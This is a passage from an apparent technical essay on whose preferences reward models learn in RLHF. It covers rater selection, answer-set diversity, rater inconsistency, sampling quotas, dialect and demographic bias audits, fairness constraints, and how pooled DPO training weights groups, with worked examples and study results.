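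The effect on a minority depends on what the model is uncertain about. If the model tracks each group separately and measures its uncertainty well, it will be more uncertain about a group with little data, and that group will be asked more questions. But a model can be confident and wrong about a group it has little data on. The Stanford chapter adds that the model may remain more uncertain about a well-represented group with complicated preferences, so that group may keep getting questions instead. If the model has only one set of scores for everybody, nothing in it directs questions to the minority.

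Selecting raters by reliability can be worse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes a common approach that gives each annotator $j$ a reliability parameter, written here as $\kappa_j$, and chooses the annotator and the comparison together. The annotator prefers the first answer with probability $p = \sigma(\kappa_j \Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference between the shared scores. The comparison provides information $\kappa_j^2\, p(1-p)$ about that difference.

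A rater may be perfectly consistent but want different things from the majority. Their choices would agree with the shared scores less often, so the model may assign them a reliability of 0.5, compared with 1 for a typical rater. On a pair whose scores differ by one point, the model would estimate that their answer provides only 30% as much information as a typical rater's. They would therefore get fewer questions, and the shared scores would keep reflecting the majority.

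Active selection can also help minorities if it is designed to. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024) tested methods that choose which annotators to ask as well as which items to label. On three datasets covering hate speech, moral values and safety, the methods captured the spread of human judgments about as well as ordinary active learning did, with a smaller budget, and modelled minority views more accurately. They worked best with a large and diverse pool of annotators. The annotators labelled items rather than comparing answers, but the experiments used real human judgments, whereas the Stanford chapter's evidence of harm comes from argument and simulation.

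Developers can test this on their own system if they have some data in which many people judged the same items. They can hide the judgments, reveal the same number of them using the active method and using random selection, and compare the resulting error for each group.

### What the answer sets leave out

Even a representative panel can only choose among the answers it sees. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model offers four secular answers, the choices of people who wanted a faith-based answer will show only which secular answer they mind least.

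To find out how often this happens, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of the five countries, with national samples matched on age, gender, education and region, and in the US also on race. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a wedding toast, and showed each person 20 of them. Each prompt came with four answers. One was the default from Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and they picked the other three to cover both ends and the middle of a range of values.

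Most of the prompts used one of two value dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from a worldwide survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. Each choice scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and a person's position on each dimension was their average score. People varied widely within every country, but the countries differed little from one another, so recruiting from more countries would not by itself have captured the disagreement.

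The researchers then had 21 leading models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to score the values in their answers. On answers that people had already labelled, GPT-4o's scores matched those labels 80–91% of the time. In English, almost all the models gave answers that expressed secular-rational and self-expression values. The researchers counted people as within the models' range if they scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions, and 41% did.

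The 41% figure leaves out every case in which someone chose the Llama default, which happened 61% of the time in the US and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. The researchers had a good reason to exclude these cases, because the default usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values and so gave that side two of the four options. But the exclusion means that the figure measures which values people favour when they have an even spread to choose from. It is weak evidence of how satisfied they are with ordinary answers, and it doesn't mean that the other 59% disliked what the models wrote.

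The coverage results are more directly relevant to preference data. When a model produced four answers independently, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% a survival one. Making the model's word choices more random didn't reliably help. The researchers then asked the model to write all four answers together and make them "represent diverse values", without saying which values. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values. With independent sampling, a rater would have to read at least 23 answers per prompt for coverage to reach 60%.

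The next experiment tested whether the wider choice helps a model learn. The researchers took PRISM's prompts and had an automatic judge choose, from each set of answers, the one that best expressed a given value. They trained Llama models on those choices, and the same judge then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means the training achieved nothing. These are the results for the smaller model trained with DPO:

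| Value to learn | Four independent answers, one model | PRISM's answers, from 21 models | Four varied answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Asking one model for varied answers worked better than collecting independent answers from 21 models. The gain held across the fine-tuning methods, though its size varied a lot. It didn't always hold when the researchers put ten example choices in the prompt instead of retraining. In that test, with survival values, the smaller model won 43% of comparisons using the varied answers and 49% using PRISM's. Zhang and colleagues regard the failure of ordinary answer sets as their stronger result, since they tested varied answers on only these two dimensions. They used varied answers to collect Community Alignment,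 which has 233,319 comparisons.

### Why more diverse raters can't supply missing options

The judge in that experiment acted like a panel made up entirely of people who hold one value and apply it to every choice. No real recruitment could represent a group more strongly, yet training on the ordinary answer sets still mostly failed.

A simple model shows why. Suppose group $g$ scores an answer as

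$$r_g(y) = q(y) + \theta_g\, t(y)$$

where $q$ is general quality, $t$ is 1 if the answer draws on faith and 0 if it doesn't, and $\theta_g$ is how much the group wants that. The group's choice between two answers depends on

$$q(y_1) - q(y_2) + \theta_g\,\big[t(y_1) - t(y_2)\big]$$

If both answers are secular, the bracket is zero and $\theta_g$ drops out. Religious and non-religious raters then choose in the same way, so no number of extra judgments on such pairs can show how the two groups differ.

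When answers that a group might prefer are rare but not absent, recruiting more of its members helps, but inefficiently. For example, a group might supply 5% of 30,000 judgments, or 1,500. If 15% of the answer sets include a traditional option, at most 225 of the group's judgments can show whether it prefers one. Including a traditional option in 60% of the sets raises that maximum to 900. Recruitment alone would require four times as many judgments from the group to achieve the same increase. The developer still needs the group's members, though, because showing varied answers only to the majority would reveal only the majority's tastes.

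An analyst can check a sample of answer sets for the features that groups are likely to disagree about, and count how many sets offer a real choice on each. Raters can help find features the analyst hasn't thought of. In a pilot study with about 200 people per country, Zhang and colleagues invited participants to describe the answer they wanted when none of the options suited them. If one group does this much more often than others, the options probably don't suit that group. The check is worth repeating with each new version, because the model being trained often generates the options for the next round.

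### Inconsistent, tired and excluded raters

Even when the right people see the right options, their judgments may not reflect what they want. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person had rated nearly identical material more than once. In PRISM, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 such pairs. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful requests are, when two requests had the same meaning but different wording, annotators scored them more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One annotator gave a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safeguards the maximum harm score in one wording and zero in another.

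These inconsistencies have several causes. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a PRISM participant had given clearly different scores to the same exchange. They judged that 25 involved exchanges, such as routine greetings, that gave the participant nothing to form a preference about. In 14, two reasonable standards conflicted, as when a neutral answer to a controversial question can seem either balanced or evasive. Four looked like confusion about the task, and one like a real but unsettled opinion. Developers can give less weight to exchanges that elicit no preference, but conflicting standards call for a clearer question, and confusion about the task calls for a better interface.

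Many developers remove unreliable raters, which in PluriHarms would leave the stricter panel described earlier. Consistency and strictness may be linked partly because of the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing unreliable raters improves the reward model.

Filters can also remove some groups more than others. Community Alignment removed more than 350 annotators who repeatedly failed quality checks. One check used questions with a single sensible answer. Another graded the annotators' written explanations, which had to be in English even when the annotator was judging answers in Hindi or Portuguese. This rule could exclude careful annotators who write English poorly. An analyst should compare removal rates across groups, then train the reward model with and without the removed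 annotators to see which groups' results change.

Working conditions may matter too, though the stress effect that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose is still a hypothesis. Most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labelling rather than from ranking answers. Annotators who rank answers might still carry strain over from moderation work, or they might find the conversations they rank distressing.

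Averaging wouldn't remove such a shift, because shared conditions push everyone the same way. Effects roughly cancel when they push some people towards an answer and others away from it, as tiredness might. On a pair that would otherwise split evenly, a three-point shift is hard to distinguish from noise with 100 judgments, where the standard error is five points. With 10,000, the standard error is half a point, and the shift looks like a solid finding about what people want. Checks based on agreement between raters would miss it, because it wouldn't make them disagree.

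Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out five predictions, effect sizes that would count as support, and a pilot study that outsiders could run on public models. For instance, they propose measuring how soon and how strongly an answer validates someone's feelings before it offers anything else. Testing some of the predictions requires developers' private data, because preference datasets rarely record workload, breaks or what annotators saw earlier. A developer whose staff both compare answers and moderate content could test the hypothesis more directly by randomly assigning each person to compare answers before or after a moderation shift. If the two groups' choices matched, that would count against the hypothesis for that workplace.

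### Choosing a sampling plan

After deciding what to show people and under what conditions, the developer still has to choose how many judgments to collect from each group. Suppose the groups make up 80%, 15% and 5% of users, the budget is 10,000 independent judgments, and the reward model is right about 70% of the time for everyone. The middle plan below guarantees at least 1,370 judgments from each group, the number needed to detect a five-point gap according to the earlier calculation.

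| Plan | Judgments per group | Margin of error per group, in points | Equivalent proportional sample for the overall figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 8,000 / 1,500 / 500 | 1.0 / 2.3 / 4.0 | 10,000 |
| Minimum of 1,370 | 7,130 / 1,500 / 1,370 | 1.1 / 2.3 / 2.4 | 9,400 |
| Equal quotas | 3,333 each | 1.6 each | 5,000 |

The last column gives the size of the proportional sample that would measure overall accuracy equally well, assuming the analyst weights the groups back to their true sizes.

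Proportional sampling is the simplest plan and measures the overall figure best, but it leaves the smallest group with a margin of error of four points either way. Equal quotas reduce that margin to 1.6 points, but they measure the overall figure only as well as proportional sampling would with half the budget. The minimum quota gives the smallest group most of that improvement and reduces the overall figure's precision only as much as a budget cut of about 6% would.

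Quotas also have practical drawbacks. Developers need to know which groups people belong to before asking for their preferences, and the number of quotas grows quickly when they cover combinations of attributes. Members of small groups may be hard to find or need more support. Balancing a dataset after collecting it is wasteful. For example, the balanced subset of Community Alignment leaves out 39% of the dataset's annotators.

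Adaptive sampling within strata fixes each group's total and lets an active learner choose the people and comparisons within the group. The Stanford chapter recommends this to keep some of active learning's efficiency without neglecting any group. The gain is likely to be smallest in small groups, where the learner has few people to choose from. The chosen comparisons are also unusually hard, so accuracy on them will understate the model's accuracy for that group on ordinary pairs. A developer can avoid this by filling each group's minimum quota with randomly chosen people and comparisons, holding out part of that random sample as a test set, and using adaptive selection only for judgments beyond the minimum.

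## Testing whether the model fits some users worse

A developer can ask the right people, offer them real choices and still get a reward model that predicts one group's choices worse than another's. Four causes can produce the same gap in accuracy:

- The model may have seen too few of the group's judgments.
- The group's labels may be noisier, which lowers the ceiling on any model's accuracy.
- The group's choices may depend on something the model has no input for, such as how busy the judge was.
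- The language model underneath the reward model may handle the group's way of writing badly and misread the answers it has to score.

Each cause needs a different remedy, but an analyst who doesn't identify the cause will probably recommend more data, because that is the obvious response to poor accuracy.

### Context the model can't see

Because the Bradley-Terry model gives every option a fixed score, other options can't change the odds between two papers. This assumption is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). For papers $j$ and $k$ and a third paper $\ell$,

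$$\frac{P(j \mid \{j,k\})}{P(k \mid \{j,k\})} = \frac{P(j \mid \{j,k,\ell\})}{P(k \mid \{j,k,\ell\})}$$

Suppose a reviewer choosing between papers $j$ and $k$ picks $j$ twice as often as $k$. If a third paper $\ell$ joins the list and takes 40% of the choices, the model must split the other 60% in the same ratio, with 40% for $j$ and 20% for $k$. This assumption greatly reduces the data needed, since ten papers need only ten scores instead of a probability for each of 3.6 million possible rankings. But it fails if an outstanding third paper makes a decent one look mediocre, which is one of the Stanford chapter's examples.

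Preference data for language models mostly compares two options at a time, but an analyst can still test whether fixed scores fit. If a group picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each step is worth one point, so the group should pick A over C 88% of the time. No set of fixed scores can reproduce choices that go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that this can happen when different qualities decide different comparisons.

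To handle workload, the Stanford chapter adds a term to the score:

$$H_{ij} = U_i^\top V_j - \lambda n_i$$

Here $U_i$ describes what reviewer $i$ cares about and $V_j$ describes paper $j$, so their product is the paper's appeal to that reviewer. The reviewer has already handled $n_i$ papers in this round, and each one reduces their willingness to take on another by $\lambda$.

This term works well for predicting whether a reviewer will accept a paper. Suppose a paper's appeal is 1, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the chance of accepting is $\sigma(H_{ij})$. A reviewer who has handled no papers accepts 73% of the time, and one who has handled four accepts 27% of the time. A model without the term, trained on equal numbers of both kinds of reviewer, would predict 50% for everyone.

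For comparisons between two papers, however, the term does nothing. It takes the same amount off both scores, so it cancels when the model subtracts one from the other. An analyst who adds it to ordinary comparison data will see no improvement and may wrongly conclude that workload doesn't matter. To affect a comparison, workload has to count more against some papers than others, for example through the effort $d_j$ that each paper demands:

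$$H_{ij} = U_i^\top V_j - \lambda n_i d_j$$

Suppose paper A has one point more appeal than paper B but takes more effort to review, and each paper a reviewer has already reviewed takes half a point off A's lead. Fresh reviewers pick A 73% of the time. After four papers, A trails by one point, and reviewers pick it 27% of the time. If fresh reviewers supply 80% of the comparisons and these overloaded reviewers supply the rest, A wins 64% overall, so a model without workload predicts A for everyone. That model is right about 73% of fresh reviewers' choices and 27% of overloaded reviewers' choices. A model with a workload term is right 73% of the time for both groups. Collecting ten times as much data in the same proportions would not change the simpler model's error rates.

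In the Stanford chapter's simulation, a standard model fits reviewers with light loads well and overloaded ones badly, while a model that includes workload fits both about equally. The simulated reviewers were programmed to respond to workload, so the result shows that a model can recover such an effect, but not how large the effect is among real reviewers. Including workload also requires more data and a record of each reviewer's workload, which preference datasets rarely include. For a chatbot, the missing context might be the time of day or what the user asked earlier.

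### Finding the cause

The analysis starts with a plot of each group's error against its own amount of data. One point per group isn't enough, because large and small groups differ in other ways too. It is better to train the model several times on increasing fractions of one group's judgments, leave everyone else's data alone, and measure the error on that group's unseen choices each time. The results often follow a curve of roughly this form:

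$$e_g(n) = f_g + a_g\, n^{-b}$$

Here $e_g(n)$ is group $g$'s error with $n$ judgments, $f_g$ is the floor the error approaches, and $a_g$ and $b$ determine how fast it approaches that floor. The illustration below uses $b = 0.5$.

| Judgments from the group | Error, group A | Error, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 45% | 38% |
| 1,600 | 35% | 36% |
| 6,400 | 30% | 35% |
| Floor | 25% | 34% |

If group A has supplied 1,600 judgments and group B 6,400, the error is 35% for both. Quadrupling the data would cut A's error by five points and B's by half a point. If B's members rarely contradict themselves on repeated pairs, B's error floor comes mostly from the model's misfit rather than from noise.

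The next test is to retrain on a balanced sample of the same total size and check how every group's error changes. If a small group improves a lot while the others barely change, it probably lacked data. If its gain comes with a similar loss elsewhere, the groups probably have different preferences that a single score can't fit. In the reviewer example, equal numbers of fresh and overloaded reviewers would move the model's prediction from 64% to 50%, which reduces one group's error but increases the other's.

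The analyst then adds context or group terms and compares the error on people the model didn't see in training. Holding out comparisons from the same people is a weaker test, because a flexible model can learn individual habits. A constant for each group of judges cancels, as the simple workload term did, so a group term has to change how much some feature of the answer counts. As a control, the analyst can refit the model with the workload figures shuffled between judges, which should make a real effect disappear.

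These terms require data that records groups or contexts. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify hidden types of annotator, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more answers. A developer who has only anonymous pairwise choices may therefore have to collect new data before looking for such types.

To test whether the model has trouble with the group's variety of the language, the analyst rewrites the same prompts and answers in that variety and keeps the original labels. If accuracy falls, and the rewriting preserved which answer was better, the drop cannot be due to the group's tastes or inconsistency among its raters.

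| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Error keeps falling as the group's data grows, and other groups barely change | Too few data | More judgments from the group |
| Error levels off, and members often contradict themselves | Noisy labels | Clearer questions or more ratings per item |
| Error levels off, members are consistent, and a context term lowers it | Unmodelled context | Recording the context and modelling it |
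| Error levels off, members are consistent, and a group term lowers it | Different preferences | Separate scores, or an explicit rule for combining groups |
| Error rises when the same content is rewritten in the group's variety | Language handling | Text in that variety, or another base model |

Several causes can occur together. For example, speakers of a dialect may be rare in the preference data and also write in a way the base model handles badly. The tests still help because each changes one thing at a time. The analyst should repeat them with several random seeds and ignore differences no larger than those between seeds.

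### Dialects and academic fields: when the groups are writers

In published audits of reward models, "group" can mean the people who judge answers, the people who write text, or the people the text describes. A reward model could predict Black raters' choices as accurately as other raters' and still handle African American Language poorly, or handle it well and still favour answers about white people.

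*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test of how reward models handle users' language. The researchers took 1,843 items from RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer, and used validated rules to rewrite the text in African American Language. All 17 reward models they tested were less accurate on the rewritten text, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most, and 12 of the drops were statistically significant. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but preferred the answer that gave the PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

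Each item kept its label after rewriting, so the drop looks like a language problem. The main weakness is the rewriting itself. African American Language speakers rated the text produced by the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, so unnatural text may explain some of the drop. Every model scored mainstream answers higher than their machine-rewritten versions, but results on human-written text were mixed. On 2,365 pairs written or translated by people, nine models significantly favoured the African American Language version and six the mainstream one. Those texts were mostly social media posts, scored without a prompt, so they aren't a clean test either.

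Mire and colleagues suggest that accuracy drops partly because the dialect is rare in preference data. A developer could test this by adding copies of labelled pairs, rewritten in the dialect, to the training set. If the accuracy gap closes, preference training was the problem, and if it doesn't, the base model is the more likely source.

All 17 models scored answers in mainstream English higher, even when the prompt was in African American Language. Speakers of the dialect may not always object to this. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less desirable than one that used standard English. An analyst therefore has to ask speakers what they prefer before counting this tendency as a poor fit.

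Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) defined groups by occupation in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*. They gave eight reward models 2,000 paper titles from each of eight academic fields, each with its real abstract as the answer, and compared the fields' average scores. They assumed that expert-written abstracts are equally good in every field, so a fair model should score the fields equally. All eight models showed significant differences, and in every model at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields differed.

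These differences are weak evidence of how well the models fit each field's writers. Bradley-Terry training compares answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't determine how high one prompt's scores should be relative to another's. Adding three points to every physics abstract's score, while leaving economics scores unchanged, wouldn't change any predicted choice. The gap would matter if a developer kept only answers above a fixed score, because that would discard more economics answers than physics answers.

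The same problem affects the finding that better reward models are fairer. Song and colleagues measure disparity by dividing the largest gap between fields by the model's average score, which depends on an arbitrary zero point. The top-ranked model, Nemotron-4-340B, had the second-smallest disparity of the eight models by that measure, but the second-largest when they compared differences between fields with the spread within fields.

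### People described in the text

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) changed only the race or gender mentioned in a prompt and scored identical answers under both versions. A recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored them about 0.24 points higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. The paper points out that this constant difference doesn't affect GRPO, a training method that compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt. But the reward model also scored answers higher if they were written for the version of the prompt it was scoring, which does affect training because it rewards the model being trained for tailoring its answers to the person's race or gender.

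*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found a related problem in reward models for images. The race and gender of the people shown significantly predicted an image's score, so a developer who selects images by these scores also filters them by demographics.

None of this measures whether Black or female users get answers they like. A developer should test for both problems, because fixing one may not fix the other.

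### Raters and survey respondents

For evidence about whose choices a reward model predicts, the most direct large study is Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*. They ran nine reward models on PRISM and checked how often each model ranked two answers in the same order as the participant who had rated them. For each of nine attributes, they reported the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement. These are the ranges across the nine models:

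| Attribute | Gap in agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8–16.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5–8.4 |
| Location | 2.7–8.1 |
| Gender | 0.8–5.6 |
| Age | 1.0–5.4 |

The religion figures probably exaggerate the real differences, because the gap between best and worst grows by chance when some groups are small. One model's 10.1-point gap between religions wasn't statistically significant. Differences by ethnicity were significant for all nine models, and differences by location were significant for eight. However, the test wrongly treated each person's comparisons as independent of one another.

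The study provides little evidence about what causes the gaps. Li and colleagues suggest that an uneven supply of annotators around the world explains them, but they didn't vary the supply and retrain. PRISM's participants also chose their own topics, so a group could have lower agreement just because it asked more divisive questions. However, two reward models with the same base but different preference data had gaps of 14.9 and 9.9 points between religions, and 8.1 and 5.1 between locations. Their shared base can't explain the difference, so the preference data is a plausible source.

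In a separate test, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group and then scored the answers. Answers given as a non-religious person scored higher on average than those given as a member of any religion. GPT-4o was imitating the groups, whose real members neither wrote nor rated the answers, so a low score could reflect a poor imitation as easily as a bias against the views expressed.

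*Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) compared seven reward models with survey answers from 60 groups of Americans. Each model scored the possible answers to 493 questions. Yang then converted the scores into percentages and measured how close they came to each group's answers. The survey respondents had not judged or written any chatbot answers.

How closely a reward model matched a group depended more on the model than on the group, but the models ranked the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.05 for citizenship. The best-matched people included Southerners with less formal education, so the models didn't always favour the most privileged. Prompting the models to take a particular group's view didn't overcome their biases.

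Yang's measure depends on how far apart a model's scores are. A model that scores all the options almost equally produces nearly equal percentages, which will be close to the answers of any evenly divided group. A good match can therefore mean either that the model has learned a group's opinions or that it barely distinguishes between the options.

### Does a group's own data help?

In *Whose Preferences?*, Agis Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024) had annotators read pairs of similar online comments about different groups of people and judge whether a moderator should treat the two alike. The researchers trained a classifier on each annotator group's labels, plus one on everybody's, and tested all of them on every group. The classifier trained on a group's own labels usually wasn't the best at predicting that group's choices, though it should be if the group's preferences are distinctive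 and the model has enough data.

A group's own classifier came out best for only two of the nine groups, white annotators and those under 38. These are some of the results, as balanced accuracy, where 50% is chance:

| Tested on | Trained on the same group | Trained on the other group | Trained on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 66.5% | 58.1% | 64.5% |
| Non-white | 55.6% | 58.4% | 57.4% |
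| Under 38 | 60.5% | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| 38 and over | 59.1% | 62.9% | 66.0% |

All three classifiers predicted the judgments of annotators aged 38 and over more accurately than those of younger annotators. This suggests that the cause is something in the labels, such as less disagreement among the older annotators, rather than a lack of training data from the younger ones. Adding everyone else's judgments also made predictions for the older group much more accurate, so training a separate model for each group can lose more accuracy by using less data than it gains by matching the group more closely.

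The result is weaker evidence about preferences than it first appears. Agis Lerner and colleagues did not have enough data on annotators' own opinions, so they trained the classifiers on annotators' guesses about what the average American would say. People with quite different opinions may make similar guesses, which would favour pooling.

Across 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, the study also found that the classifier trained on everyone's data was more accurate for groups with more annotators ($p = 0.015$), which suggests that the amount of data matters. An ensemble in which each group's classifier had one vote significantly improved accuracy for nine of the 24 groups and significantly reduced it for none. But it helped some large groups as well as small ones, and combining several models often improves accuracy regardless of how the data is split. Comparing it with an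 ensemble trained on random splits of the data would show how much of the gain came from giving groups equal votes.

A more recent study, *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026), seems to show that the number of annotators in a group hardly affects how well a model fits that group. The study compared four small language models with people who had rated offensive comments. The largest group was 169 men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. When the researchers built each model's profile from three other datasets, only about 22% of these men were among the quarter of annotators most similar to that profile, the lowest share of any of the ten groups. For women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania, the figure was about 29%.

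Lai and colleagues conclude that recruiting more annotators from a group won't be enough to align models with it, and they suspect a bias in the pretraining text. Their experiment doesn't test the claim about recruitment, because the models weren't trained on these men's ratings, so the size of the group in the test data couldn't affect how they classified the comments. With 169 people, the 22% is also only about one standard error below the 25% expected by chance. When the profile came from the same dataset as the annotators, the men's share ranged from 13% to 27% depending on the model.

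The study gives a good reason not to treat a group's size in a dataset as proof that a model fits that group. To find out whether more of these men's judgments would help, a developer would have to train on different numbers of those judgments and plot the error.

### Training under a fairness constraint

A developer who finds a gap can try to remove it through further training. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two reward models to give equal scores to answers that GPT-4o had written for different groups. The average gap in agreement fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points in one model and from 5.5 to 3.1 in the other. General quality also fell, and the second model's score on a benchmark of difficult chat questions dropped from 84.9 to 73.9. Taken to the extreme, the method would give every answer the same score, which would eliminate the group gap but make the model useless.

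Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, put the constraint on predictions instead. Let $q_g$ be the average probability that the reward model gives to the answers group $g$ actually chose. Training minimises the usual Bradley-Terry loss subject to

$$|q_1 - q_g| \le \gamma_g \quad \text{for every other group } g$$

where group 1 is a reference group and $\gamma_g$ is the permitted gap. The training alternates between improving the predictions and raising the penalty for any gap that is still too large. Comparing every group with one reference keeps the number of constraints manageable, and any two groups can then differ by at most the sum of their tolerances. Other versions compare correctly and incorrectly ranked pairs separately, or compare groups only among people who share an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age.

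Choi and colleagues prove a bound on how far the resulting gaps can exceed their targets. One part of the bound shrinks with more computation, and another is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of examples from the smallest group. With 100 examples, that second part is ten times as large as with 10,000, so the guarantee is weakest for the groups most likely to need it.

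They trained reward models on PRISM and tested them on BBQ, a benchmark that checks whether models rely on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. With the best version of the constraint, the bias score for Google's Gemma-2-2B fell from 14.7 to 6.8, while accuracy on the same questions dropped from 63.9% to 63.2%. For two other small models, bias fell by 0.6 to 3.4 points.

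These results don't show how much the constraint contributed, because the comparison was with the original language models. An ordinary reward model trained on PRISM without the constraint might also have reduced the bias. On census employment data, the gap between groups' average predictions was 0.7 points with the constraint and 3.7 without it, with no loss of accuracy, but that task involves no preferences. The groups also changed between training and testing, since PRISM's groups are raters and BBQ's are the people described in its questions. Less stereotyping is worth having, but it doesn't show that the model predicts each group of raters equally well.

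A constraint can't supply information that the data or the model lacks. With noisier labels, it may equalise the predictions only by making everyone else's worse. For missing context, the reviewer example shows what happens on a single pair of papers:

| Model | Average probability given to fresh reviewers' choices | Average probability given to overloaded reviewers' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56% | 44% |
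| Constrained to equality | 50% | 50% |
| With workload added | 61% | 61% |

The constraint closes the gap by making the model rate the two papers equally, while the workload term closes it by improving predictions for both groups. Developers also need group labels to apply the constraint, and it protects only the labelled groups. In the reviewer example, the model could satisfy a constraint between senior and junior reviewers on average while still fitting overloaded reviewers in both groups poorly.

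## Finding out whose preferences count most when they are combined

Groups may want different things, even if a developer asks the right people and the model fits each group as well as it can. One set of scores can't satisfy them all, so the training objective determines whose preferences win. Developers usually pool everyone's comparisons and train on them without choosing a rule for this, which in effect gives each comparison one vote.

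### The weights hidden in pooled data

DPO adjusts the policy to agree with the recorded choices as closely as possible. When someone chooses answer $y_c$ over $y_r$ in comparison $i$, the policy's margin is

$$m_i = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi(y_r)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right]$$

and the loss is the average of $-\log \sigma(m_i)$ over all the comparisons. If group A supplied $n_A$ of them and group B supplied $n_B$, that average splits into two parts:

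$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{n_A}{n_A+n_B}\,\mathcal{L}_A + \frac{n_B}{n_A+n_B}\,\mathcal{L}_B$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_A$ is the average loss on A's comparisons and $\mathcal{L}_B$ is the average loss on B's. With 900 comparisons from A and 100 from B, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The loss of an ordinary reward model has the same weights, because it is also an average over comparisons.

Suppose everyone in A prefers the first of two answers and everyone in B prefers the second. Each comparison pulls the model towards the chosen answer, in proportion to the chance the model gives the other answer of winning. Training settles when the model gives the first answer a 90% chance of winning. At that point, each of B's 100 comparisons pulls nine times as hard as each of A's 900, so the two groups' pulls balance (900 × 0.1 = 100 × 0.9).

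Each group's weight here is its share of the comparisons, not its share of the people. If 300 senior reviewers supply 20 comparisons each and 700 juniors supply four each, the seniors have 68% of the weight. They would have 30% if every person counted equally and 50% if both groups counted equally. A majority of the comparisons in a preference dataset can therefore come from a minority of the people, so an analyst should work out all three figures before describing a preference as the majority's.

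The reference policy influences the result separately from the comparisons, through the text and example answers that shaped the model before preference training. Lambert gives the reward implicit in DPO as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so the policy starts at the reference policy and the comparisons determine how far it moves from there. The table shows how often the finished policy gives A's preferred answer when β is 1 and the groups disagree completely, as above.

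| Weights on the comparisons | Reference policy split 50:50 | Reference policy split 70:30 for A's answer |
|---|---|---|
| By volume, 900 to 100 | 90% | 95% |
| Equal for each group | 50% | 70% |

The Stanford chapter conflates the two channels. It gives the weight $n_A/(n_A+n_B)$ correctly but attributes it to the reference policy. To fix the imbalance, it proposes averaging separate reference policies with equal weight. In this example, that would move the reference policy from 70:30 to 50:50 but still leave A's answer at 90%. Reweighting only the comparisons would leave A's answer at 70%. An analyst has to check who supplied each kind of data, then change one channel at a time to see how much it contributes.

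### Why pooling can elect an answer that most people would vote down

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that ordinary Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule, when judgments depend on "hidden context". Hidden context is anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the model, such as who is judging or which standard they apply. An answer's Borda count here is its average chance of beating another answer. The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a model that can give any answer any score.

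The Borda count gives the same winner as a majority vote when there are two answers, but it may not when there are three. Suppose a chatbot can give a short answer, a detailed one or a rambling one. From best to worst, 60% of its users rank them short, detailed, rambling, and the other 40% rank them detailed, rambling, short.

| Answer | Against short | Against detailed | Against rambling | Borda count |
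|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Detailed | 40% | – | 100% | **70%** |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The short answer beats each of the others by 60 to 40, but the detailed answer has the highest Borda count, so the reward model scores it highest. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these figures predicts that the detailed answer beats the short one 58% of the time, but the actual figure is 40%. If the developer had left out the rambling answer, the short one would have won, even though nobody prefers the rambling answer to the detailed one.

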